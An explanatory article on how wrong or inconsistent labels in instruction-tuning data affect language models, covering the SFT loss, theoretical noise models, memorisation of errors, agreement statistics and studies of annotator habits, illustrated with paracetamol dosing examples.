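# Label quality and annotation consistency in instruction tuning

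## Demonstrations, labels and the ways they go wrong

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained language model to follow instructions. The model gets most of its knowledge earlier, during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of web text, books and code. A pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, because web pages contain both. In instruction tuning, each example, or demonstration, pairs an instruction with the response that the model should imitate, and training raises the probability the model gives to that response. Instruction tuning is one use of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the general name for this kind of training.

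A model that learns by imitation also learns the faults in its examples. Annotators (the people who write, label or rate training examples) make mistakes, templates read the wrong database field, and models used to generate examples make things up. The model learns from these faulty examples in the same way as from careful answers. A developer's options for dealing with a fault depend on its kind, and the kinds are easy to confuse.

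### The loss

Write $x$ for an instruction and $y$ for its response, a string of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. SFT adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations. As *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) explains the objective, the model predicts each token of the response from the instruction and from the response tokens before it. The loss, a token-by-token cross-entropy, is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that comes next in the demonstration.

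Suppose a demonstration pairs the instruction "How many 500 mg paracetamol tablets can an adult take in 24 hours?" with the response "Eight tablets.", treated here as three tokens. If the model gives "Eight" a probability of 0.5, then "tablets" 0.8, then the full stop 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8 − ln 0.9, which is about 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. If the annotator had instead typed "Eighty", and the model gave that token a probability of 0.001, that token alone would add about 6.9 to the loss. The loss doesn't depend on whether the response is true, so training would push the model to make "Eighty" likelier, even though the model had good reason to give it a low probability.

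The training loss is summed over response tokens only. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, masks out everything except the assistant's turns, so 27.0 billion of its 44.5 billion tokens count towards the loss. Because the sum is over tokens rather than examples, longer responses count for more. In the same dataset, mathematics and coding-agent demonstrations make up 18.8% of the examples but 49.1% of the tokens in the loss. The noise rate is the share of training examples whose label is wrong, so a noise rate of 5% can affect much more or much less than 5% of the tokens in the loss, depending on how long the wrong responses are.

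### When the label is a paragraph

In classification, a label is a category, such as spam or not spam, and a wrong label is the wrong category. In instruction tuning, the label is the whole response, and most instructions have many good responses. For example, the UK NHS's *About paracetamol for adults* gives the dose as one or two 500 mg tablets, with at least four hours between doses and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. NHS Fife (2025), a Scottish health board, gives the usual dose as two tablets up to four times a day and the daily limit as 4000 mg. Ireland's HSE sets the daily limit at eight tablets, taken in four doses. A patient could safely follow any of these, but a model that had learned the Scottish wording would have a high loss on the Irish wording, even though the daily limit is the same.

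A label has to be judged against the intended response, which is what the model should answer under the developers' policy. That is normally a range of answers, so a mismatch between two texts cannot show that a label is wrong. Parts of the policy are also hard to write down. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists safety, politeness and tone among the properties that are hard to specify as a single correct response.

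A paragraph can also be partly wrong. If "four hours" in the NHS advice is changed to "two hours", the answer becomes dangerous even though the rest is still correct. For *DONKII* (2023), a benchmark for detecting errors in instruction data, Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues had experts judge whether outputs contained errors. Even the experts sometimes missed crucial details and changed their verdicts after talking to each other, so the team settled cases by discussion instead of majority vote.

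### Where the responses come from

Weber-Genzel and colleagues sort instruction datasets by origin. The earliest ones were converted from existing datasets, using a template that a person wrote and a program filled in from each record. For example, a drug database with a column for the maximum daily dose yields the question "What is the most of this drug an adult can take in a day?" and its answer for every drug. The answer is a heuristic label, which a template, rule, filter or model produces without a person judging that example. Human-authored datasets come from hired annotators, or from forums and wikis that dataset builders search for good answers. For model-authored datasets, builders show a language model a few demonstrations and prompt it to write more.

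Instruction datasets often mix examples from different origins. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) describes the roughly 77,600 training examples behind a family of Polish models. People wrote or adapted 49% of them, 44% were converted from existing sources, and other models generated 7%. All three kinds had problems. Converted examples were so repetitive that the team by default took no more than 1,000 from any one source, to protect the models' conversational ability. Many samples that annotators adapted from open datasets were simplistic or wrong. A GPT-4-style email in Polish opened with a literal translation of "I hope this message finds you well", which is unidiomatic in Polish.

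Cost still leads developers to have models write responses. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) points out that instructions cover so many fields that good handwritten responses require experts in each. Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human annotation and took their 9.01 million demonstrations from 17 public datasets, several of which already contain responses from DeepSeek, Qwen and other models. The roughly 2.3 million demonstrations for the reasoning version of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, also rely on reasoning that other models wrote. Much of this data has labels that no person has judged individually.

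### SFT beside preference ratings and reinforcement learning

In the pipeline that became standard after 2022, developers first fine-tune the language model on demonstrations (SFT). People then compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

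Recent recipes combine these parts differently. Chang and colleagues start with SFT, run six stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, instruction following and agent work, and leave preference-based rewards to the end. *Olmo 3* goes from SFT to direct preference optimisation, which trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, and then to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional reward model, which needs extensive human ratings, and keeps only a small set of human annotations. *K2-Horizon* (2026) puts SFT last for its largest model. The K2 Team trains five specialists with reinforcement learning, merges them, and then uses demonstrations to fill the gaps. That final SFT took 8.6 of the 13.3 days of training after the pretraining stages.

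The order of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning affects how long a fault in a demonstration can survive. If SFT comes first, reinforcement learning may later remove the fault, provided the reward penalizes it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses that reinforcement learning only reshapes attempts the model already makes, so it cannot easily supply what the demonstrations left out. If SFT comes last, no reinforcement learning follows to correct its faults.

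### Four faults in one answer

Suppose a developer's policy on the paracetamol question is to give the standard adult limit, mention that people under 50 kg may need less, and refer the user to the leaflet. The dataset has a few hundred demonstrations for similar questions.

**Random errors** are slips that nothing about the question or the annotator predicts, such as typing "80 tablets" for "8 tablets". Two people rarely make the same slip, so a second reader will usually catch it. If three people check a figure independently and each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time. Aggregation, which combines several judgements of one example into a single label, is best suited to correcting random errors.

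**Systematic bias** repeats the same error across examples. Suppose a template reads the wrong column of a drug table and presents one drug's maximum single dose, 1000 mg, as its daily limit. It makes the same mistake for every other drug in the table. Generating another hundred examples from that template adds a hundred more wrong answers, and a majority vote wouldn't reveal the error because every example contains it. The developer has to correct the template and regenerate the data.

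Individual annotators can also be biased. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, distinguish noise, which is random variability in judgements of the same case, from bias, which is error in a consistent direction. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, simulate annotators whose wrong answers are always off by the same amount, so the error can be predicted from the annotator and the true label. They also use a real dataset in which 4,048 crowdworkers, hired per task through a platform, marked Wikipedia comments as personal attacks or not. The workers' agreement with the reference label ranged from 0.09 to 1.00, where coin-flipping would give about 0.5. A worker at 0.09 has either judged very few comments or read the scale backwards. If a developer notices that the scale was reversed, they can flip the labels and keep them.

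**Inconsistency.** Half the demonstrations give the limit, and the other half decline to give medical advice and send the user to a pharmacist. No sentence in either half is false, so a checker who reads the demonstrations one at a time, without the policy at hand, may pass them all. The inconsistency shows only when someone compares demonstrations for similar instructions. The annotators need a rule about when to answer, and someone then has to rewrite the demonstrations that break it. Pęzik and colleagues describe a harmless case in which early PLLuM models, like real Polish emails, varied in whether the line after the greeting started with a capital. Fewer than 100 well-written email demonstrations were enough to establish the preferred convention.

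**Annotators can reasonably disagree.** One annotator gives the paracetamol limit immediately. Another first asks whether the user is taking a cold remedy, since those often contain paracetamol too, a warning that NHS Fife also gives. Both give the correct limit and satisfy the policy, so neither label is wrong, and a developer who deletes the rarer one as noise loses a good answer. The developer can keep both, or choose a house style and say openly that it is a choice.

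Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) make the same distinction in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. Annotation errors have invalid causes, such as sloppiness or misread instructions, and better training or clearer guidelines reduce them, while legitimate variation in human judgement should be kept. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which over 30% of examples showed disagreement, and pure error explained under a quarter of those cases. These figures come from ratings, not demonstrations, but they are still relevant because people who write responses make the same choices about length, tone and caution that raters disagree over.

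*VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset of judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, adds a step to tell errors from disagreement. Annotators explain each label and afterwards judge whether the explanations hold up. When annotators reject their own reasoning for a label, that label is a good candidate for an error.

The boundary between inconsistency and reasonable disagreement also depends on the policy. If the policy required asking about other medicines first, the direct answer would be an error. If it didn't cover refusals, the split between answering and declining would be an unresolved disagreement. A developer without a written policy therefore has no principled way to tell the two apart.

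### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which several annotators give the same labels to the same items. Two people who each write a paragraph about paracetamol will almost never produce the same text, so for demonstrations the statistic applies to judgements about the responses, such as accept or reject. The simplest measure is the share of items on which the annotators match. As James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, warns, that share overstates reliability when one label is much commoner than the other, because annotators then often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

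$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matches and $p_e$ the share to expect if each annotator labelled at random while keeping to their own overall rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 paracetamol demonstrations:

| | Reviewer B accepts | Reviewer B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
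| **Reviewer A accepts** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Reviewer A rejects** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 90 of the 100 demonstrations, so observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.90. Each accepts 90%, so the agreement expected by chance is $p_e$ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. The low figure is fair because the reviewers agree on only five of the 15 demonstrations that at least one of them rejected. If each had accepted half the demonstrations, the same 90 matches would have given a kappa of 0.80.

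A low kappa can have different causes. In *BAIT* (2026), two trained annotators looked for triggers of cognitive bias in 50 news articles. For one rare category, they agreed on 45 articles (90%), but chance alone would have produced 87% agreement, so kappa was 0.23. For another category, kappa was 0.47 because the annotators applied different thresholds, with one marking 24 articles and the other 11. Discussing the guidelines might fix this problem, but you can't identify it from kappa alone.

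A common rule of thumb treats agreement values above 0.6 as acceptable and above 0.8 as strong, though James notes that no such thresholds are generally accepted. Whether annotations meet these thresholds can also depend on the statistic used. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered a yes-or-no question for which only 11.8% of answers were "yes". Kappa for several annotators was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rare answers, was 0.846 on the same data. These annotators were grading model responses, but reviewers of demonstrations face the same imbalance whenever most demonstrations pass.

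High agreement shows only that annotators are consistent. James observes that it can arise from biased guidelines, and that tight deadlines may inflate it by encouraging superficial judgements. Suppose a misprint in the reviewers' guideline sheet puts the daily paracetamol limit at ten tablets instead of eight. Of 100 demonstrations, 60 say ten and 40 say eight. Both reviewers accept the 60 and reject the 40, so kappa is 1 even though every verdict is wrong. Adding a third reviewer with the same sheet would not correct the error. Thomas and colleagues give a classroom example in which annotators who define student engagement as raising hands can agree almost perfectly while they all miss the quiet students who are paying attention. To catch a shared mistake, the developer has to compare a sample of the labels with a source outside the annotation process, which in the first example is the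 paracetamol leaflet.

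## What theory predicts when training labels are wrong

When a question has a short list of possible answers, theory predicts fairly exactly how wrong labels affect a model. Random errors do less harm than one might expect, but the model learns errors that follow a pattern. Theory is much less exact when the answer is a paragraph.

### Training copies the mixture

Suppose a dataset asks many times how many 500 mg paracetamol tablets an adult can take in 24 hours, with the options four, six, eight and ten. Let $q(y)$ be the share of demonstrations that give answer $y$, and $p(y)$ the probability that the model gives it. The average loss on this question splits into two parts:

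$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y) \;=\; -\sum_y q(y)\log q(y) \;+\; \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The first part depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The second part is never negative, and it is zero only when $p(y) = q(y)$ for every answer. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the trained model therefore reproduces the distribution of responses in the dataset, including the errors. If several annotators contributed, that distribution is the average of their individual response distributions, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Transcendence*.

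An annotator who knows the answer 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four options at random will get 775 of 1,000 demonstrations right, 700 from knowledge and 75 from the 300 guesses. A model trained on these demonstrations learns to give the right answer a probability of 0.775 and each wrong answer 0.075. A model that gave the right answer 0.97 and each wrong answer 0.01 would be more accurate, but training pushes away from it because its average loss on these demonstrations is 1.06, against 0.78 for the model that matches the annotator's answer frequencies.

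How much this matters depends on how the model picks its answer. If it always takes the most likely option (greedy decoding), it answers "eight" every time, which removes the annotator's errors. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, it is wrong 22.5% of the time, exactly as often as the annotator. Most systems let the developer choose something in between with a temperature setting, which raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 raises the right answer's share from 77.5% to about 97%.

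Zhang and colleagues prove that if every annotator is equally likely to have answered any given question, a model that samples at temperature 1 cannot do better on average than the best annotator. They also show that sampling at a low temperature works like a majority vote and can sometimes beat the best annotator. In their chess experiments, a model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outplay those players, which the researchers link to less variety in the data.

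A model can be much more accurate than the sources it is trained on. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places, simulated 100 sources that each had only 20% of the facts right, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on what the sources wrote. With greedy decoding, the model got over 80% of the facts right, because the sources made different mistakes and no single wrong answer appeared often. At temperature 1, it stayed close to 20%.

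The same arithmetic gives the noise rate at which voting fails. With $K$ options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the right answer remains the most common until the noise rate reaches $(K-1)/K$, which is 75% for four options. If all the errors fall on the same wrong option, the limit is 50% for any number of options.

### Two answers and a flip rate

With two possible answers, every error lands on the same wrong option. Suppose each label is wrong with probability $r$, whatever the question. Write $\eta$ for the probability that the true answer to a question is "yes", and $\tilde\eta$ for the probability that its label is "yes". Then

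$$\tilde\eta = (1-r)\,\eta + r\,(1-\eta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde\eta - \tfrac12 = (1-2r)\left(\eta - \tfrac12\right)$$

The margin, meaning the difference between the probability of a "yes" label and 1/2, shrinks by the factor $(1-2r)$ but keeps its sign, so if "yes" was the more likely label, it still is.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, calculated how much more data a learner needs when labels are noisy, if it has a finite list of candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees least with the labels. Suppose each label is wrong with probability $r$, independently of whether a rule is wrong on that case. A rule that is wrong on a share $d$ of cases disagrees with the labels when either the rule or the label is wrong, but not both, which happens at rate $d(1-r) + (1-d)r = r + d(1-2r)$. The correct rule disagrees at rate $r$, so the gap between the two is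 $d(1-2r)$, which shrinks and takes more data to detect as $r$ rises toward $1/2$.

A percentage observed in $m$ examples typically differs from the true one by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$. If the gap between two rules' true percentages is halved, telling them apart therefore takes four times as many examples. The data needed grows roughly as $1/(1-2r)^2$, where $r$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. The table compares the correct rule with a rule that is wrong on 10% of cases.

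| Noise rate | Correct rule disagrees with labels | Bad rule disagrees with labels | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 1 |
| 20% | 20% | 26% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 30% | 34% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 40% | 42% | 25 times |
| 49% | 49% | 49.2% | 2,500 times |

At a noise rate of 50%, the gap is zero because the labels are as random as coin tosses, and no amount of data helps. Above 50%, the labels carry information again, but about the opposite rule, as when a crowdworker reads the rating scale backwards. A learner that doesn't know whether the noise rate is above or below 50% cannot tell the rule from its reverse, so Angluin and Laird assume it is below 50%.

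A neural network doesn't search a list of rules, and Angluin and Laird show that even for very simple kinds of rule the search can be too hard for a computer. The table is therefore a better guide to how quickly the need for data grows with the error rate than to the exact amount needed. A developer who can get three times the data may be able to tolerate 20% random errors, but very few could get the 100 times needed to offset 45%.

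### Four models of noise

The results above assume that an error is equally likely on every example. Researchers relax that assumption in stages, and the conclusions become less reassuring at each stage.

| Noise model | What the chance of an error depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | An annotator's finger slips |
| Class-dependent | The right answer | Annotators mark safe doses as unsafe more often than the reverse |
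| Instance-dependent | The instruction itself | Annotators get questions about light adults wrong |
| Annotator-specific | Who gave the label | One annotator checks the leaflet and another guesses |

Uniform noise is a special case of class-dependent noise, which is a special case of instance-dependent noise. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) defines class-dependent noise as having an error rate that is the same for every example of a class but may differ between classes. With more than two classes, a matrix gives the probability of mistaking each class for each other class.

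Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed the class-dependent model for two classes. Let annotators mark a share $\rho_+$ of true "yes" cases as "no", and a share $\rho_-$ of true "no" cases as "yes". Then $\tilde\eta = \rho_- + (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,\eta$. The margin shrinks again, and now the tipping point moves too. A model that learned from these labels answers "yes" only when

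$$\eta > \frac{\tfrac12-\rho_-}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}$$

Suppose cautious annotators judge whether two medicines are safe to take together, and they mark 40% of the safe pairs as unsafe but only 5% of the unsafe pairs as safe. A model trained on their labels will label a pair safe only if the true probability that it is safe is above 0.45/0.55, or about 82%, even though nobody chose that threshold.

If the annotators mark 60% of the safe pairs as unsafe and 10% of the unsafe pairs as safe, the formula gives a threshold of 1.33. No probability can be that high, so the model never calls any pair safe. The labels are still informative, because a "safe" label is four times as common on safe pairs as on unsafe ones. Natarajan and colleagues prove that a learner who knows the two error rates can correct for these errors by weighting the two kinds of mistake differently, as long as the rates add up to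 less than 1. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) explains that the noisy labels are still positively correlated with the true ones under this condition. If the two rates are equal, each must be below one half, which is Angluin and Laird's limit.

To model annotator-specific noise, Ghiasvand and colleagues give each annotator $i$ an expertise $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1. They model the label as a blend of the model's prediction, with weight $\beta_i$, and a uniform guess over the $K$ options, with weight $1-\beta_i$. In the paracetamol example, $\beta = 0.7$ and $K = 4$. They use the blend as a training objective, so that labels from weak annotators count for less. However, the formula represents every error as a uniform guess, so it doesn't describe errors that come from an annotator's firm wrong belief.

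### When the errors follow a pattern

The reassuring results do not extend to instance-dependent noise. Angluin and Laird give an example with two cases, a and b, for which the right answer is always "yes". Case a makes up 10% of the data and is mislabeled 60% of the time, while case b makes up the other 90% and is mislabeled 48% of the time. Overall, 49.2% of labels are wrong, just under the 50% limit. But the rule "yes to b, no to a" disagrees with only 47.2% of the labels, so a learner that picks the best-fitting rule will choose it over the correct one.

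A low overall noise rate can hide a group of questions where most labels are wrong. For example, a dataset might ask whether a given adult can take eight paracetamol tablets a day. One question in ten is about someone who weighs under 50 kg, and the policy says the answer should mention that this person may need less. Annotators miss this 60% of the time and mislabel 2% of the other questions. Only 7.8% of all labels are wrong, so a developer who read a random sample would probably be satisfied. But a model that learned from these labels and picked the most likely answer would tell every adult under 50 kg that they can take eight tablets.

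More data makes this worse. The wrong answer has the majority about 75% of the time with 11 demonstrations about light adults, and about 98% of the time with 101. Under uniform noise, the extra demonstrations would have made the right answer more likely to have the majority.

The template that gives every drug's maximum single dose as its daily limit is the extreme case, because $q(y)$ is 1 for the wrong answer and greedy decoding cannot recover the right one. The model may also extend the error to drugs that were never in the table, since "daily limit = single dose" is a simple rule that fits all the examples.

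Theorists have paid less attention to label errors that depend on the individual example than to simpler kinds. According to *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), earlier work on designing loss functions that tolerate label noise dealt only with uniform and class-dependent errors.

### Which team wrote the demonstration

Inconsistency can also turn into a pattern. Suppose two teams write demonstrations about medicines. Team A gives the dose, and Team B declines and refers the user to a pharmacist. The model never sees which team wrote a demonstration, so it learns the average of the two habits, weighted by how likely each team $t$ is to have written about an instruction like $x$:

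$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\; p_t(y\mid x)$$

If the manager assigns instructions at random, the weights are the same for every topic. A model that samples its responses would then answer some users and refuse others who asked the same thing.

Managers more often assign work by topic. Suppose Team A wrote 90% of the demonstrations about painkillers and Team B wrote 90% of those about antidepressants. The topic now predicts the team, so the model learns to decline 10% of painkiller questions and 90% of antidepressant questions. With greedy decoding, it answers every painkiller question and no antidepressant questions. Someone testing the model might conclude that the developer thinks antidepressants are riskier, when the difference came only from how the work was assigned. More data from the same two teams would reinforce this pattern. Any other feature of the instruction that correlates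 with the team, such as British spelling or a particular format, can have the same effect.

This sensitivity to who writes about what is sometimes useful. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can beat all its sources if each source writes mostly about what it knows, because the weights then favour whoever is right. Team A and Team B have no such link between what they write about and what they know.

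Networks find hidden groups of this kind even when the labels don't identify them. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, labelled small photographs as "animal" or "object" and relabelled 30% of the cats as objects. The labels did not distinguish cats from dogs or horses. Once trained to make no errors on its training set, the network classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects and got the other animals mostly right. A simpler network that couldn't tell cats from dogs did not reproduce the pattern. A more capable model can therefore learn labelling errors confined to a narrower group.

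### Early learning, then memorisation

The cat result also conflicts with the voting argument. Since 70% of the cats had the right label and the network gave its top answer for each photograph, it should have called every cat an animal. Nakkiran and Bansal found that it didn't because it had trained long enough to fit every individual label. When they stopped training earlier, the network no longer reproduced the 30% error rate.

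The gradient determines which way training moves the model's parameters. Each example pulls on the model with a force equal to the difference between the model's probability and the label. Suppose the correct answer to 100 yes-or-no examples is "yes", but 20 are labelled "no". At the start, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, so every example pulls with force 0.5. The 80 correct labels pull with a total force of 40 and the 20 wrong ones with 10, so the model moves towards "yes". At a probability of 0.95, the correct labels pull with a total force of only 80 × 0.05 = 4, while the wrong ones pull with 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the model moves back towards "no".

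If the model could not tell the 100 examples apart, its predicted probability of "yes" would settle at 0.8, matching the mixture of labels. But a large network can memorise the labels, using details unique to each example to answer "no" on the 20 and "yes" on the 80, and the loss keeps falling as it does so.

In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) proved that both stages occur even in a simple linear classifier with enough input dimensions. They also showed both stages in a network trained on images with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, then later learned the wrong labels.

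Language models often behave in the same way. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) scrambled up to half of the labels in a dataset of news text and fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained model, to mark the names. Performance on new text rose quickly, stayed flat for several epochs (passes through the dataset), and then fell as the model memorised the errors. With 30% of the labels scrambled, a model from the flat stretch was only 0.9% worse than one trained on clean labels. The same network without pretraining had no flat stretch.

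A model may also memorise wrong labels without getting worse on other examples. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small language models on 40,000 four-digit sums, 5% of them with wrong answers. By step 4,000 the models gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums, although they had never seen those answers. After step 5,000 they gave the wrong answers from the training data instead, but still solved new sums almost perfectly. When Du and colleagues read out the predictions layer by layer, the correct sum appeared in a middle layer and the memorised one replaced it in later layers. The models had stored the errors as exceptions while still computing the correct sums. Du and colleagues expect that this would no longer hold at higher noise rates.

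Each extra epoch makes the model more likely to fit individual label errors. Duplicates have much the same effect, because the model trains on a response five times per epoch if it appears five times in the dataset.

Stopping training early is less reliable than these results suggest, partly because models tend to learn first what many examples share, which includes any systematic bias in the labels. Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) built *NoiseBench* to compare real errors made by experts, crowdworkers, rules and a language model with simulated errors at similar rates. Models memorised the real errors immediately and the simulated ones only later. The real errors were also more plausible, such as labelling "Swiss" as a place. Models can fit even random errors before they fit the correct labels. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), this happened in networks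 that learned arithmetic from the whole dataset at every step.

Stopping early can also be unnecessary. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise*, trained image networks on pictures of cats and dogs, with randomly labelled pictures of cars making up 20% of the data. Small networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars, but large, deep ones did best after they had memorised every car. The same happened when the random labels were on cats and dogs. This is hard to reconcile with Nakkiran and Bansal's result on cats. One difference is that their label errors were all in the same direction, while random labels on cats and dogs produce errors in both directions, which partly cancel.

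*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) tested a stopping rule in small networks that worked at low noise and failed at high noise. So theory explains why the length of training matters, but developers can't use it to decide when to stop. They need held-out examples whose labels someone has checked, because a biased model would score well on held-out examples with the same bias as its training data.

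### What changes with long responses

Zhang and colleagues' result assumes a finite set of outputs, unlimited data and a training set that covers every input. None of these assumptions holds for instruction tuning. Most instructions appear once, with one response, so the model can't average several answers to the same question. It averages over instructions that it treats as similar, and no theorem establishes which those are. Chess has the same problem after about move 15, when almost every position is new. The chess models still played better than the players they were trained on, so the result can hold even when its assumptions fail, but nobody has proved under what conditions it does.

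The noise rate also becomes ambiguous. If a paragraph has one wrong figure among 60 tokens, the demonstration is wrong, but the other 59 tokens are still correct training targets. A limit of one half could apply to responses, sentences or tokens, with very different results. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites the limit and measures how much accuracy is lost at noise rates up to 40%. Its wrong labels are answers to other questions for question answering, and unrelated sentences for translation. This keeps the noise rate well defined, but few annotators would make such errors.

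Errors in a long response can add up. If a response contains 20 facts and the model has an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong, it gets all 20 right only about 82% of the time. In practice, the errors aren't independent, since a wrong figure early on can lead to a wrong recommendation later.

Majority voting is affected most, because it works when the right answers match, and good paragraphs rarely share their wording. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations for a question give the paracetamol limit, and a third of those begin with "Eight", a third with "Adults" and a third with "No". The other 40% decline, and they all begin with "Sorry" because they come from one template. The most likely first token is "Sorry", at 0.4 against 0.2 for each of the others, so greedy decoding produces a refusal every time, although most of the demonstrations answered. Low temperature, which removed the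 errors in the four-option question, here turns a minority fault into the model's only behaviour. Faults from templates are especially likely to dominate in this way because templated responses vary less in wording than those people write.

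## Studies of the people who write and judge responses

Errors that annotators share do more damage than individual slips, so studies of annotators are useful mainly for showing which errors are shared. Some of these studies cover annotators who write the text a model learns from, and others cover annotators who score or compare existing responses. Developers use ratings mostly to train reward models, but people who check demonstrations before training do a very similar job and will probably overlook the same things that raters do.

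### Writers have recognisable habits

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether a model picks up the habits of the particular people who wrote its training data. They used three English datasets for which they knew who wrote each example. For MNLI, 380 annotators wrote about 402,500 sentences, each of which followed from a given sentence, contradicted it or did neither. For OpenBookQA, 84 annotators wrote 5,457 multiple-choice science questions along with the wrong options. For CommonsenseQA, 132 annotators wrote 11,096 questions about everyday knowledge. A small group wrote most of the examples, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

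Geva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three datasets, with and without a code identifying each example's writer. The code raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The code contains no information about the subject matter, so it can help only if a writer's habits make the answer easier to predict, for instance if one person tends to make the right option the longest.

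Geva and colleagues trained BERT to identify the five most productive annotators of each dataset from the text alone. They scored it with F1, which combines how many of a writer's examples the model finds with how often it is right when it names that writer. A perfect score is 1. On CommonsenseQA, the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. For the annotator who wrote a quarter of OpenBookQA, the score was 0.8. Scores were below 0.5 on MNLI, where the work was spread over more people.

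They then tested the model on new annotators by holding out five groups of five, training on everyone else, and comparing the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups. On the other two datasets, it fell for some groups and rose for others. The held-out sets were tiny (the 23-point drop comes from about 44 questions), so the direction of the OpenBookQA result is more reliable than its size.

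A model might score lower on one annotator's examples because that person writes harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out one productive annotator at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that person's examples into the training set and removed the same number of other examples. If difficulty were the cause, this swap should have made little difference. Accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had lacked training on the writer's style. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed, perhaps because the dataset is much larger and no single writer dominates it.

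The annotators in these experiments wrote questions, and the model only chose an answer. In instruction tuning the model generates the text, so it can copy a writer's habits directly. If five people write most of a dataset's medical demonstrations, a developer who tests the model on more demonstrations from the same five will overestimate its performance. Geva and colleagues recommend having different people write the training and test sets.

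### Guidelines spread habits of their own

Sometimes the shared habit comes from the people who set the task. For *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) obtained the instructions that crowdworkers had received for 14 English benchmarks, most of them for question answering. The instructions described the task and gave a few example items. For each benchmark, the researchers found the most common word pattern in the examples, then counted how often it appeared in what the crowdworkers wrote.

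| Benchmark | Pattern | Share of example items | Share of test items crowdworkers wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO, event duration | "How long…" | 100% | 87.6% |
| ClariQ | "Are you…", "Would you…", "Do you…" | 72.2% | 89% |
| DROP | "How many yards…", "How many points…" and similar | 70% | 62.5% |
| Quoref | "What is the name…" and similar | 36.4% | 60% |
| HybridQA | "Which is…", "Which was…" and similar | 29.4% | 15.1% |
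| Average over all benchmarks | | 72.7% | 62% |

In five of the 14 datasets, including Quoref and ClariQ, the pattern was more common in the crowdworkers' items than in the examples they had copied it from.

Because people might use "How long" to ask about duration even without seeing examples, Parmar and colleagues collected new questions for MC-TACO and Quoref with the examples removed from the instructions. The patterns became substantially rarer, so the examples caused at least part of the effect. The researchers suggest showing each worker a different random sample from a varied and growing pool of examples.

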